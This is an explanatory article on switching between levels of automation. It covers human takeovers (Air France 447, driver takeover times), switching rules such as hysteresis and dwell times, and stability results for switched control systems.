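# Switching between levels of automation and the cost of restoring human control

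## Levels of automation and transfers of control

Many machines can do the same job with more or less human involvement. For example, a pilot can fly an airliner by hand or let the autopilot follow the whole route, and most flights include some of each. The *level of automation* is how much of a task the machine does and whether it needs a person's approval to act. The level rises when work or authority moves to the machine and falls when it moves back to a person. A *handover* is the whole process of passing control between person and machine, in either direction. A *takeover* is a handover in which the person takes control from the machine.

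Air France flight 447 is a well-documented case of a takeover that went wrong. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 and was cruising at about 35,000 feet with autopilot and automatic thrust engaged. At 2 h 10 min 05, the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot flying the aircraft said "I have the controls", and within ten seconds he had pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but in that time the aircraft had started to climb and had lost about 50 knots. It then stalled and hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot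 disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

In the narrow sense, this takeover was over almost at once, when the autopilot disconnected and a human had the controls. But the crew never realized that the aircraft had stalled. The *return cost* of a takeover is the time, errors and lost performance caused by giving control back to a human, and here it was about as high as it can be. One reason is that, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The investigators also attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection. The Flight Safety Foundation treats this reaction as a major factor, though not the only one.

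### The ten levels and the four functions

The usual scale of levels comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote submersibles and their manipulator arms, and proposed ten levels. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. In paraphrase:

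1. The computer gives no help and the human does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it determines that it should.
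10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

A single number for the level of automation is too coarse for most machines, because they automate some parts of a job heavily and others hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions that can each have a different level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

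Inagaki gives examples of each. Radar gathers information, and more advanced systems also filter it. For example, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to around 400 feet, so that the noise does not distract the crew. The enhanced ground proximity warning system does analysis, combining a terrain database with the aircraft's position, altitude and flight path to work out whether it is heading for a hillside. The collision avoidance system TCAS makes a decision. When another aircraft comes too close, it calls out "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should start climbing within five seconds, though they may ignore the advice if they are certain it is wrong. That puts TCAS at level 4. The example of action is a photocopier, which can sort and staple the pages or leave either job to the user.

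The split matters because analysis can be automatic when action is not. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when its ground proximity system sounded. The pilots immediately began an escape climb, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier in the descent, and the aircraft crashed. The warning was automatic, but retracting the brakes was left to the pilots. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes whenever the pilot applied maximum thrust could have prevented the accident, since it is hard to think of a reason to want both at once. On flight 447, automatic analysis likewise continued after the autopilot disconnected and stopped flying the aircraft, with the stall warning sounding continuously for 54 seconds.

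Researchers disagree about how much these models can predict. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the predictions often fail to match what people see in practice. One reason may be that levels mainly describe the machine rather than the person. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, try to fix this for cars by describing what both the driver and the car are doing at a given moment. Suppose two drivers have identical cars that steer and keep their speed without help, and one driver is watching the road while the other is asleep. The cars are at the same level, but Lu and colleagues put the two driver-car pairs in different states, a distinction that anyone planning a takeover needs to make.

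### Consent mode and veto mode

Levels 5 and 6 are easy to confuse because at both, the machine selects an action and tells the human before doing anything. In *consent mode* (level 5) it then acts only if the human approves, whereas in *veto mode* (level 6) it acts unless the human stops it in time. The two modes differ only when the human doesn't respond, in which case the machine acts in veto mode but not in consent mode.

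People can be silent because they agree, but also because they are busy or never saw the message, and the machine usually has no way of knowing which. Consider only the proposals that nobody answers in time. Let $g$ be the share of them that are good, $B$ the benefit of carrying out a good one, and $H$ the harm of carrying out a bad one, both measured against doing nothing. Consent mode drops all of these proposals and earns 0. Veto mode carries them all out and earns, on average,

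$$gB - (1-g)H.$$

Veto mode is therefore better when $gB > (1-g)H$. If a bad action does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the machine has to be right in more than ten out of eleven unanswered cases. How often people fail to answer does not enter the condition at all; it only affects how much is at stake. (This assumes that people would answer the same proposals in either mode. They may not, if they come to rely on the machine going ahead.)

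In aviation the corresponding terms are management by consent and management by exception, although the second is a little wider than veto mode because it covers any automation that can start actions on its own. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and pilots most often gave control as the reason. The preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. These are stated preferences, so they don't show which mode pilots perform better in. But the shift makes sense, because a busy pilot is more likely to fail to respond, and in consent mode the automation doesn't act until the pilot does.

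Neither management by consent nor management by exception guarantees real human control. Under management by consent, a person can approve something without understanding it. Olson and Sarter (2001) studied this problem in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, with 30 Boeing 757 pilots who flew eight descents under varying time pressure and with different displays. Under management by exception, it is hard to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers a set of incidents from a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft choose their own paths and the controller steps in only when needed. Stepping in early was attractive but hard to justify, and it added to the controller's workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult. A person also needs enough time to use a veto. If a person needs twenty seconds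 to understand a proposal and a machine nominally at level 6 waits only five, the machine is effectively operating at level 7.

### Kinds of switch

Switches between levels of automation differ in direction, in who starts them, and in whether they are planned or forced. A switch is forced when circumstances prevent staying at the current level.

| Example | Direction | Started by | Planned or forced |
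|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots engage automatic navigation for the cruise | Raising | Human | Planned |
| Pilot disconnects the autopilot to land by hand | Lowering | Human | Planned |
| Pilots disconnect the autopilot because the new runway has no equipment for automatic landing | Lowering | Human | Forced |
| Autopilot disconnects on flight 447 | Lowering | Machine | Forced |
| Car brakes automatically to avoid a collision | Raising | Machine | Forced |

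Lu and colleagues use much the same distinctions for cars. They get six types of transition because they separate optional from mandatory switches only when the driver starts them.

A forced switch need not be sudden. In Inagaki's runway example, the pilots have set up an automatic landing from the south when the wind changes, and the controller sends them round to land from the north, over mountains, on a runway where they must fly by hand. The change is stressful, but the detour gives them at least ten minutes to prepare, which the crew of flight 447 did not have.

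Designs also differ in who starts the switch. *Adaptive automation* changes its own level, while *adaptable automation* leaves the change to the human operator. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give poor task performance and high operator workload as typical triggers for adaptive automation. Inagaki adds that an adaptive system must not only change the division of work while it runs but also have criteria for when to change it. The runway switch was not adaptive by that test, because the wind and the controller prompted it and the pilots carried it out.

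All of these switches *trade* control, meaning that one party performs a function for a while and then the other takes over. The two can also *share* control by working on the same function at the same time. Inagaki distinguishes three forms of sharing. The machine can extend what a person can do, as power steering does. It can reduce the person's effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a gentle force to the steering wheel. Or the two can split the function, with the driver steering while the car controls its speed. Sharing is attractive because a driver who is still steering has less to catch up on when the machine disengages. It is unsettled whether sharing is better than trading for cars, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate.

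### The person who takes over

Three terms describe the condition of the person at the moment of a switch.

*Workload* is how much of a person's limited mental capacity their tasks use. Automation can make it too low or too high. Lu and colleagues note that operators may be underloaded while the machine works reliably and overloaded when they suddenly have to solve a problem it has caused.

*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person can perceive something without understanding it or anticipating what follows, as when a crew hears a stall warning but does not conclude that the aircraft is stalling. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers became interested in intermediate levels of automation, where the operator stays involved, partly because they were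 concerned about the loss of situation awareness.

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. Flight 447 may include an example. In the A330's normal control mode, called normal law, the computers keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft. When the airspeed readings failed, the controls reverted to alternate law, which lacks that protection. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, written by a pilot, suggests that crews who spend all their time in normal law may still think they cannot stall. This is the pilot's interpretation, not a BEA finding. If it is right, announcing the mode was not enough, because the other copilot mentioned alternate law aloud within about eleven seconds of the autopilot disconnecting.

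### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why operators should be expected to struggle when they take over from automation. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. These interventions are rare and hard, and automation has taken away the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice for them.

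She gave several reasons. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct, and someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant's current state also takes time to build, so operators on manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately has only minimal information. Watching the displays cannot make up for this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. And since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, it calls for an operator who is more skilled and less loaded than average.

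Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice on the job, so these systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge accepted that operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent. Her paper is mostly reasoning from a handful of earlier studies, but later experiments support its central claim. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of these experiments in 2014 and found, according to Lu and colleagues, that the more a system automates, the more performance suffers when the automation fails.

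This leaves three questions for anyone who builds or runs a machine with several levels of automation. The first is when to switch, because a rule that reacts quickly may also switch back and forth around its threshold, which engineers call chattering. The second is how long people take to respond to a switch and how well they perform afterwards. The third is what to do when there is no time to switch. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

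## Stability against responsiveness in switching rules

The simplest switching rule changes the level of automation when some measurement, the *trigger*, crosses a set value, the *invoking threshold*. A rule that responds to every movement of the trigger gives an overloaded operator help early, but it may also switch back and forth between levels several times a minute. Ignoring small movements makes the switches less frequent but later. The right compromise depends on how noisy the trigger is and how far it lags behind the operator's real state.

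### Five kinds of trigger

Researchers usually distinguish five kinds of trigger. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, discusses all five for the command centre of a warship. The crew there watch *tracks*, the ship's records of nearby aircraft and vessels, and must identify each one and work out whether it is a threat.

| Trigger | Example | Noise | Delay |
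|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An unidentified aircraft comes within a set range | Low | None, and the system can often predict the event |
| Operator performance | Reaction time to alerts | High | Performance drops some time after the load has risen |
| Physiology | Heart or brain activity | High | The body reacts after the load has risen |
| Model of the operator | Load estimated from the number and type of tracks | Low, but the model may be wrong about a particular person | Little, and it can show load that is still to come |
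| Hybrid | Reaction times combined with a model | Usually lower than for one measure alone | Depends on the parts |

Critical events are the clearest trigger because they depend on the outside world. On a warship, the time left to act usually corresponds to a distance. A missile flying at 300 metres per second is 100 seconds away when it is 30 kilometres from the ship, so a system can act at a chosen range if nobody has engaged the missile by then. Because this trigger doesn't measure the operator's state, De Greef and Arciszewski use it as a backup for specific events the operator has missed, and use other triggers for general overload.

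Performance is harder to measure in the field than in the laboratory. Many experiments give people an artificial second task and treat a drop in their score on it as a sign of overload, but operators in a warship's command centre can't be given an extra task just to measure their workload. Their performance on the main task can be measured instead, but few events call for a response and reaction times vary widely, so three slow responses in a row may or may not indicate overload. As an additional measure, De Greef and Arciszewski have the operator and the computer classify every track separately, and treat a growing number of disagreements as a sign that the operator is falling behind.

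Physiological measures respond after workload has risen, so a system that relies on them detects overload late. A strong response also doesn't show that the operator is failing, since people can cope by putting in extra effort. O'Hara and Higgins add that these measures can rise and fall quickly, so they may cross a threshold repeatedly.

A model can estimate workload without measuring the operator. The one that de Greef and Arciszewski use estimates it from how much of the time the operator is busy, how often they must turn to a different task or object, and how hard the information is to process. To test it, they had 18 students run a simplified ship's workstation with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the average ratings differed clearly between all three conditions. This supports the model as a whole,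 but the experiment raised all the sources of load together, so it can't show how much each one matters.

Their other experiment shows why self-rated workload is a risky trigger. Eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy ran realistic scenarios of about 20 minutes each. They performed worse in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare ones. More tracks waited for a first look, reactions were slower and more alerts piled up, but the workload ratings were no different. De Greef and Arciszewski think the operators kept their effort at a comfortable level by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the extra risk. One operator admitted he should have given the highest rating much of the time, because he had not finished the work. A system relying on these ratings would have offered no extra help in the harder scenarios.

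The officers also left more alerts waiting than their assistants did, mostly in the harder scenarios, probably because they were trained to concentrate on difficult cases. The model did not account for this difference. The study had only eight participants, so the details are uncertain, but the results support the case for hybrids, since a model can estimate how much work is coming and performance data show whether the operator is keeping up. Under high load, the same navy crews performed clearly better with an adaptive version of the system, triggered mainly by performance, than without it.

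### A workload score near its threshold

Even a good trigger fluctuates. Suppose a system reads a workload score once a second and gets these fifteen values:

68, 72, 69, 73, 71, 66, 74, 78, 80, 77, 71, 69, 72, 64, 58.

The score rises to a peak of 80 and then falls, with some noise. If automation switches on above 70 and off below 70, it switches on at seconds 2, 4, 7 and 13 and off at seconds 3, 6, 12 and 14. Switching eight times during a single busy period is called chattering, and O'Hara and Higgins warn that an operator would find automation that changes every few seconds very distracting.

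Engineers have three standard remedies.

*Hysteresis* uses different thresholds for switching on and off. If automation is set to switch on above 75 and off below 60, it switches on at second 8 and off at second 15. It now switches only twice, but help starts six seconds later than before.

A *dwell time* is the minimum time the system must stay in a mode before it can switch. With a threshold of 70 and a dwell time of five seconds, automation switches on at second 2 and cannot switch off before second 7. The score is 74 by then, so automation stays on until second 12.

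A *persistence requirement* delays a switch until the signal has stayed past the threshold for several readings. If the rule requires two consecutive readings, automation switches on at second 5, after readings of 73 and 71, and off at second 15.

The table compares these rules and some variants. The last column shows how many of the nine readings above 70 occurred while the operator had no help.

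| Rule | Switches | Help first starts | Readings above 70 without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 70 | 8 | Second 2 | 0 |
| Hysteresis, on above 72 and off below 68 | 4 | Second 4 | 1 |
| Hysteresis, on above 75 and off below 60 | 2 | Second 8 | 4 |
| Threshold 70, dwell time 3 seconds | 4 | Second 2 | 3 |
| Threshold 70, dwell time 5 seconds | 2 | Second 2 | 1 |
| Threshold 70, two readings in a row | 2 | Second 5 | 2 |
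| Threshold 70, three readings in a row | 1 (still on at the end) | Second 9 | 5 |

Each remedy delays switching in a different way. With hysteresis, the delay depends on how fast the signal moves. A score that rises steadily by one point a second takes five seconds to get from 70 to 75, and a score that settles at 73 never triggers help. The gap between the thresholds must be wide relative to the noise. The narrow version in the table still switches four times because the score can jump by eight points between readings.

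A dwell time does not delay the first switch, but it can delay the next one by up to its full length, sometimes when that switch is most needed. With a dwell time of three seconds, automation switches off at second 6, when the score dips to 66, and then has to stay off while the score climbs to 78. A five-second dwell time does better here partly by luck, because it keeps automation on during the climb.

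A persistence requirement always delays the switch. Three readings in a row take at least two seconds longer than one, even if the signal rises steadily, and a dip restarts the count. In the example, these restarts lengthen the delay to seven seconds.

No rule in the table is best in general, since a different series would change the ranking. The choice depends on whether a late switch or an unnecessary one does more harm. The same question arises in setting how soon a computer system restores software's permissions after an alarm.

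### How often a system can safely switch

Chattering can also make the machine itself unstable. Kaustubh (2014), in *The design and analysis of steering interactions between automated vehicle and human*, points out that switching between two stable systems can produce an unstable one. Each switch can leave the new controller with a larger error than the old one had, and if the next switch comes too soon, the new controller has no time to reduce it.

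A fixed dwell time can prevent this, but it is stricter than necessary. A few quick switches do no lasting harm if a long calm period follows. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe as long as it is slow on average. The condition is that in every interval of length $T$, the number of switches $N$ satisfies

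$$N \le N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the *average dwell time*. If $N_0 = 1$, the condition is the same as a fixed dwell time of $\tau$, because no interval shorter than $\tau$ can contain two switches. A larger $N_0$ allows occasional bursts of switches, provided that the system switches less often later.

How large must $\tau$ be? Let $V$ be a measure of the system's error, such as a weighted sum of squares of a car's distance from the middle of its lane, its angle to the road and so on. Suppose that between switches $V$ shrinks at a rate $\lambda$, so that after $t$ seconds it has fallen by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$, and that each switch multiplies $V$ by at most $\mu$, where $\mu$ is at least 1. After $T$ seconds and $N$ switches,

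$$V(T) \le \mu^{N} e^{-\lambda T}\, V(0) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{\left(\frac{\ln \mu}{\tau} - \lambda\right)T}\, V(0).$$

The last expression shrinks towards zero if the exponent is negative, which means that

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}.$$

The burst allowance $N_0$ does not appear in this condition. It temporarily increases the error by a factor of up to $\mu^{N_0}$, but the error still dies away.

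Suppose a switch can quadruple the error ($\mu = 4$) and the error decays at a rate of 0.5 per second. Then $\tau$ must be greater than $\ln 4 / 0.5$, or about 2.8 seconds. With $\tau = 4$ seconds and $N_0 = 3$, the system may switch up to 18 times in a minute, and $V$ is still guaranteed to end the minute below 1% of its starting value. The single threshold in the workload example produced a switch about every two seconds, which would be too fast for this guarantee if it continued. That doesn't prove the system would become unstable, because the calculation assumes that every switch quadruples the error.

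Delay makes the requirement stricter. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, studied systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal arrive late. Their stability guarantee requires an upper limit on the delays as well as a lower limit on the average dwell time. Switching slowly may therefore not be enough to ensure stability when the trigger lags, as with a physiological trigger.

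### When a dwell time traps the system in a bad mode

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, object that with a fixed dwell time, the active controller's performance may deteriorate to an unacceptable level before the rule permits another switch. This is a more serious disadvantage than slowness. If the error doubles every second in a failing mode, it grows 32-fold during a dwell time of five seconds. In a nonlinear system the error can become infinite in a finite time, so the next permitted switch may come too late.

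Their answer is a form of hysteresis that compares the controllers with each other instead of comparing one signal with fixed thresholds. The setting is a machine whose exact behaviour is unknown, such as an aircraft after a component failure, and a set of candidate controllers, each designed for one possible version of it. The system runs a model of every version in parallel and compares its predictions with what actually happens. Each candidate $p$ gets a score $s_p$ based on its model's accumulated prediction errors, so a low score means that the model fits well. The current controller stays in charge until

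$$(1+h)\,\min_p s_p \le s_{\text{current}},$$

and then the candidate with the lowest score takes over. The number $h$ is the hysteresis constant. With $h = 0.5$ and a current score of 12, a rival with a score of 9 is not good enough, because $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$. A rival with a score of 7 takes over, because $1.5 \times 7 = 10.5$.

This rule has no timer. If the current controller starts to fail badly, its score rises and the switch happens as soon as the gap is large enough. But the rule still prevents chattering. Suppose the scores can only grow. Before a controller can lose control and later regain it, its score must have grown by a factor of at least $1+h$, so each return is harder than the last. With $m$ candidates, Hespanha and colleagues show that the number of switches in an interval is at most

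$$1 + m + \frac{m}{\ln(1+h)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s_\ell(\text{end})}{\min_p s_p(\text{start})}\right),$$

where $\ell$ can be any candidate. For two candidates, $h = 0.5$ and a score that grows a hundredfold, that allows at most 25 switches. Raising $h$ to 1 reduces the limit to 16. If one candidate's score stops growing because its model is right, the switching must eventually stop.

In practice there is always noise, so the scores keep growing and switching may never stop. Designers therefore let old errors fade from the scores. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Bounds on the Number of Switchings with Scale-Independent Hysteresis*, showed that the rule then satisfies the average dwell time condition without a timer, with

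$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{2fm},$$

where $f$ is the rate at which old errors fade. With two candidates and $f = 0.05$ per second, an $h$ of about 0.75 is enough to reach the 2.8 seconds of the earlier example. The compromise between stability and responsiveness has not gone away, though. A larger $h$ means that a rival must be much better before it takes over, and a smaller $f$ means that old evidence continues to count after conditions have changed.

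The need for hysteresis also depends on how fast the system can decide. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, notes that engineers introduced hysteresis only to prevent unlimited chattering, and that the time any real computer takes to choose a controller already limits how often it can switch.

This logic is difficult to apply to a person because it assumes that at least one candidate can control the machine, and it needs an up-to-date score for candidates that are not in control. A computer can test a model's predictions while another controller is acting, but it has no comparable way to find out how well a driver looking at a phone would steer if given control now.

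### The Delft study of driver and automated steering

Kaustubh's thesis, written at Delft University of Technology, applies the average dwell time condition to a car whose steering passes back and forth between a driver and an automated system. *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver* (Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo, 2016) is a shorter version published later. In the scenario, the car is following its lane automatically when the driver sees something ahead, such as road damage, and takes over the steering to move three metres sideways into the next lane. Cruise control keeps the speed constant, and there is no other traffic.

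The researchers represented the car and the automated steering by one set of linear equations, and the car and the driver by another. They then calculated how slowly the system must switch between the two to remain stable, and got an average dwell time of 5.13 seconds. The thesis sets the time in automated mode at 1.5 seconds. Since the two modes must last 5.13 seconds on average, manual mode has to last at least

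$$2 \times 5.13 - 1.5 = 8.76 \text{ seconds}.$$

At 100 km/h the car travels more than 240 metres in 8.76 seconds. The 2016 paper repeats the 5.13 seconds but not the 1.5, so the thesis is the only source for the 8.76-second figure.

Two simulations illustrate the result. When control changed hands every second, the steering forces and the car's sideways acceleration kept oscillating. When the automation steered for 5 seconds, the driver for 15 and the automation again for 10, the oscillations died away. Both cases fit the theory, but their average dwell times of 1 and 10 seconds are far below and far above the calculated limit, so they don't show what happens at 4 or 6 seconds. The researchers also say that switching every second would be rare in normal highway driving.

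The timing of a switch within the manoeuvre also mattered. Kaustubh and colleagues varied the driver's *gain*, or how strongly the driver corrects an error, and described a high gain as stressed driving and a low one as relaxed. With a stressed driver, switching ten seconds or more into the simulation led to severe oscillations. Drivers who looked further ahead kept closer to the intended path. At higher speeds, the researchers had to lower the gain to keep the car within 30 centimetres of its path, from 2 at 90 km/h to 1.2 at 120 km/h. Limiting how often the system switches therefore can't guarantee that a particular switch will go smoothly.

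The main weakness is the driver model. In the stability calculation, the driver is a delayed linear controller that looks a fixed distance ahead and corrects errors with a fixed gain. The simulations add a more detailed model of the arms and muscles. In both, the driver steers as competently in the first second after a takeover as in the tenth. Neither represents a driver who has to look up from a phone, work out which lane they are in or check whether the automation is still on.

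The thesis's treatment of situation awareness is especially limited. It reduces awareness to a single number, the "time to switch", which is meant to be shorter for an alert driver than for a distracted one. But the stability condition uses the same number for a different quantity, the time the system spends in a mode. The model also switches control on a timer, while in a real car the driver or the situation would trigger the switch. And the switch is all or nothing, so the model cannot represent a driver and a car steering together for a few seconds. Kaustubh and colleagues suggest future work on blended control and on switches triggered by the driver's force on the wheel.

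The 5.13 seconds is therefore a property of one set of equations, not the time a driver needs. It shows that a car's steering can require a minimum time between transfers of control, even with a driver who is never confused.

### The operator's understanding

All of these theorems put limits on the physical state of a machine, which in the Delft study means quantities such as the car's position, its angle to the road and the angle of its wheels. None of these variables describes what the driver believes, so a switch can fully meet the mathematical standard and still leave the driver unsure who is steering.

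Control engineers aim for what Morse calls "bumpless" transfer, in which the control signal does not jump when one controller replaces another. This is good for the machine, but it removes a jolt that might have helped a person notice the change. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators are poor at monitoring changes of mode and often don't know that one has happened. A smooth switch therefore needs some other signal to make it noticeable.

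The theorems also assume that errors shrink between switches if the system stays in one mode for long enough, which may not be true of people. Time helps an operator who is looking at the right information, but one who misunderstands the situation may act on that misunderstanding and make things worse. On flight 447, switches were very infrequent on average, since the autopilot had flown for hours before it disconnected, but the crew's understanding of the situation did not improve with time. In the theorems' terms, the human mode was itself unstable, and limiting how often the system switches cannot correct for that.

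A minimum time in each configuration may still help people, because rapid changes make it hard to keep track of who is responsible for what. But O'Hara and Higgins say only that each configuration should last long enough not to confuse the operator. Setting the minimum in seconds requires experiments on people taking over real tasks.

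## What it costs to give control back to a human

In driving experiments, people typically press the brake or turn the steering wheel about three seconds after the car signals them to take over. Researchers report this time more often than any other measure, but it covers only the first part of regaining control. A driver who has just braked may not know what is in the next lane, and may need much longer to steer as steadily as someone who has been driving all along.

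### The stages of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the time before the driver's first action into steps: perceiving the request, processing it, choosing a response, and moving the hands and feet back to the controls. The table rearranges these steps and adds two things needed for a full account of the handover: rebuilding situation awareness and the time control takes to stabilize.

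| Stage | What the driver does | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees, hears or feels the request | Time until the eyes first move |
| Leaving the current task | Looks up, puts the phone down, takes hold of the wheel | Time until the eyes are on the road and the hands on the wheel |
| Rebuilding situation awareness | Works out where the other vehicles are and what they will do | Time until the first mirror check, which is only a partial sign |
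| Deciding | Chooses whether to brake, steer or do both | No direct measure |
| Acting | Presses a pedal or turns the wheel | Takeover time |
| Settling | Makes corrections until the car is steady | Lane position and steering, compared with ordinary manual driving |

The stages can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still looking around, or brake before understanding what is wrong, so an early first action doesn't show that the driver has completed the earlier stages. Many experiments also count as little as a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as a first action, whether or not it was the right response.

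One way to write the whole cost is to compare the driver with someone who never gave up control. Let $e(t)$ be the driver's error $t$ seconds after the request, for example the distance from the middle of the lane. Let $e_0$ be the usual error in manual driving, and $T$ the time at which the driver is back to that level. The cost is then

$$C = \int_0^{T} \bigl(e(t) - e_0\bigr)\,dt.$$

If the automation keeps steering until the driver acts, the error stays small until then, and nearly all of the return cost comes afterwards. If the automation stops steering when it requests a takeover, the error can start growing immediately. Two drivers who both take three seconds to respond can therefore have very different return costs. This comparison excludes cases in which the driver runs out of time and crashes.

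### Time to the first action

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the fast end, de Winter, Stanton, Price and Mistry ran simulator experiments that required an intervention about every three minutes, and drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds to take over.

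The *time budget* explains much of this range. It is the time from when the need to act can first be known to the last moment when acting helps. In experiments that compared a long budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over with the long one. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had found the same pattern in a review of 25 earlier studies. With budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, the average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds.

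Drivers with more time may use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position before they take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. The average time drivers take in an emergency doesn't show how long they would take when unhurried, or vice versa.

Most earlier studies had tested emergency handovers, although planned ones, such as those before a motorway exit, are more common. Eriksson and Stanton therefore tested unhurried handovers in a simulator. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and switched between automated and manual control when the car prompted them. They took longer to resume control than drivers in earlier published studies. Those who were reading responded more slowly than those who were monitoring, and their times varied more.

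*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 simulator drivers, apparently the same people, with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. Times in the table are in seconds, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the times.

| Direction | Setting | Median | Interquartile range | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver to automation | Simulator | 4.20 | 1.96 | 2.82 | 23.88 |
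| Driver to automation | Motorway | 3.18 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 25.16 |
| Automation to driver | Simulator | 4.56 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 25.75 |
| Automation to driver | Motorway | 3.08 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 15.41 |

The median response times are similar for taking control back and giving it up. If taking control back is harder, most of the difference must arise afterwards.

The motorway drivers took over about 1.5 seconds faster than the simulator drivers, but the difference may have little to do with being on a real road. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a central screen, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The motorway drivers had also completed extra training for insurance purposes, and the experimenters had told them to keep track of whether the automation was on.

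Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between times in the simulator and times on the road, which they take as support for simulator research. But they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The result suggests that the two distributions have similar shapes. Because different people drove in each setting, it can't show that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on a road.

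### The slowest drivers

If a car allows only enough time for the average driver to take over, many other drivers will have too little. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the main advice from Stanton's team is for designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average. At 70 miles per hour, the median motorway driver in the table travelled about 96 metres before taking over, while the slowest response corresponds to about 480 metres.

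A rough calculation shows how far the average can mislead. A few slow responses pull the mean of a set of takeover times above its median, and from 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mean is about 1.123 times the median. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, then

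$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123, \qquad \text{so } \sigma \approx 0.48.$$

With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds, and the slower part of the distribution looks like this:

| Time since the request | Share of drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 2.4 seconds | Half |
| 5.3 seconds | 1 in 20 |
| 7.4 seconds | 1 in 100 |
| 10.7 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |

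With a time budget of seven seconds, about one driver in 70 would not have started to act before time ran out, although drivers take less than three seconds on average to start. This estimate is only illustrative because it combines urgent and relaxed situations, and drivers respond faster when they can see that time is short.

Very slow responses may be more common than the log-normal model implies. Under the model, about one takeover in 2,400 should take five times the median response time, but the motorway drivers made only about 144 takeovers and the slowest took that long. This single case could be due to chance, or to caution, since the experimenters had told drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe.

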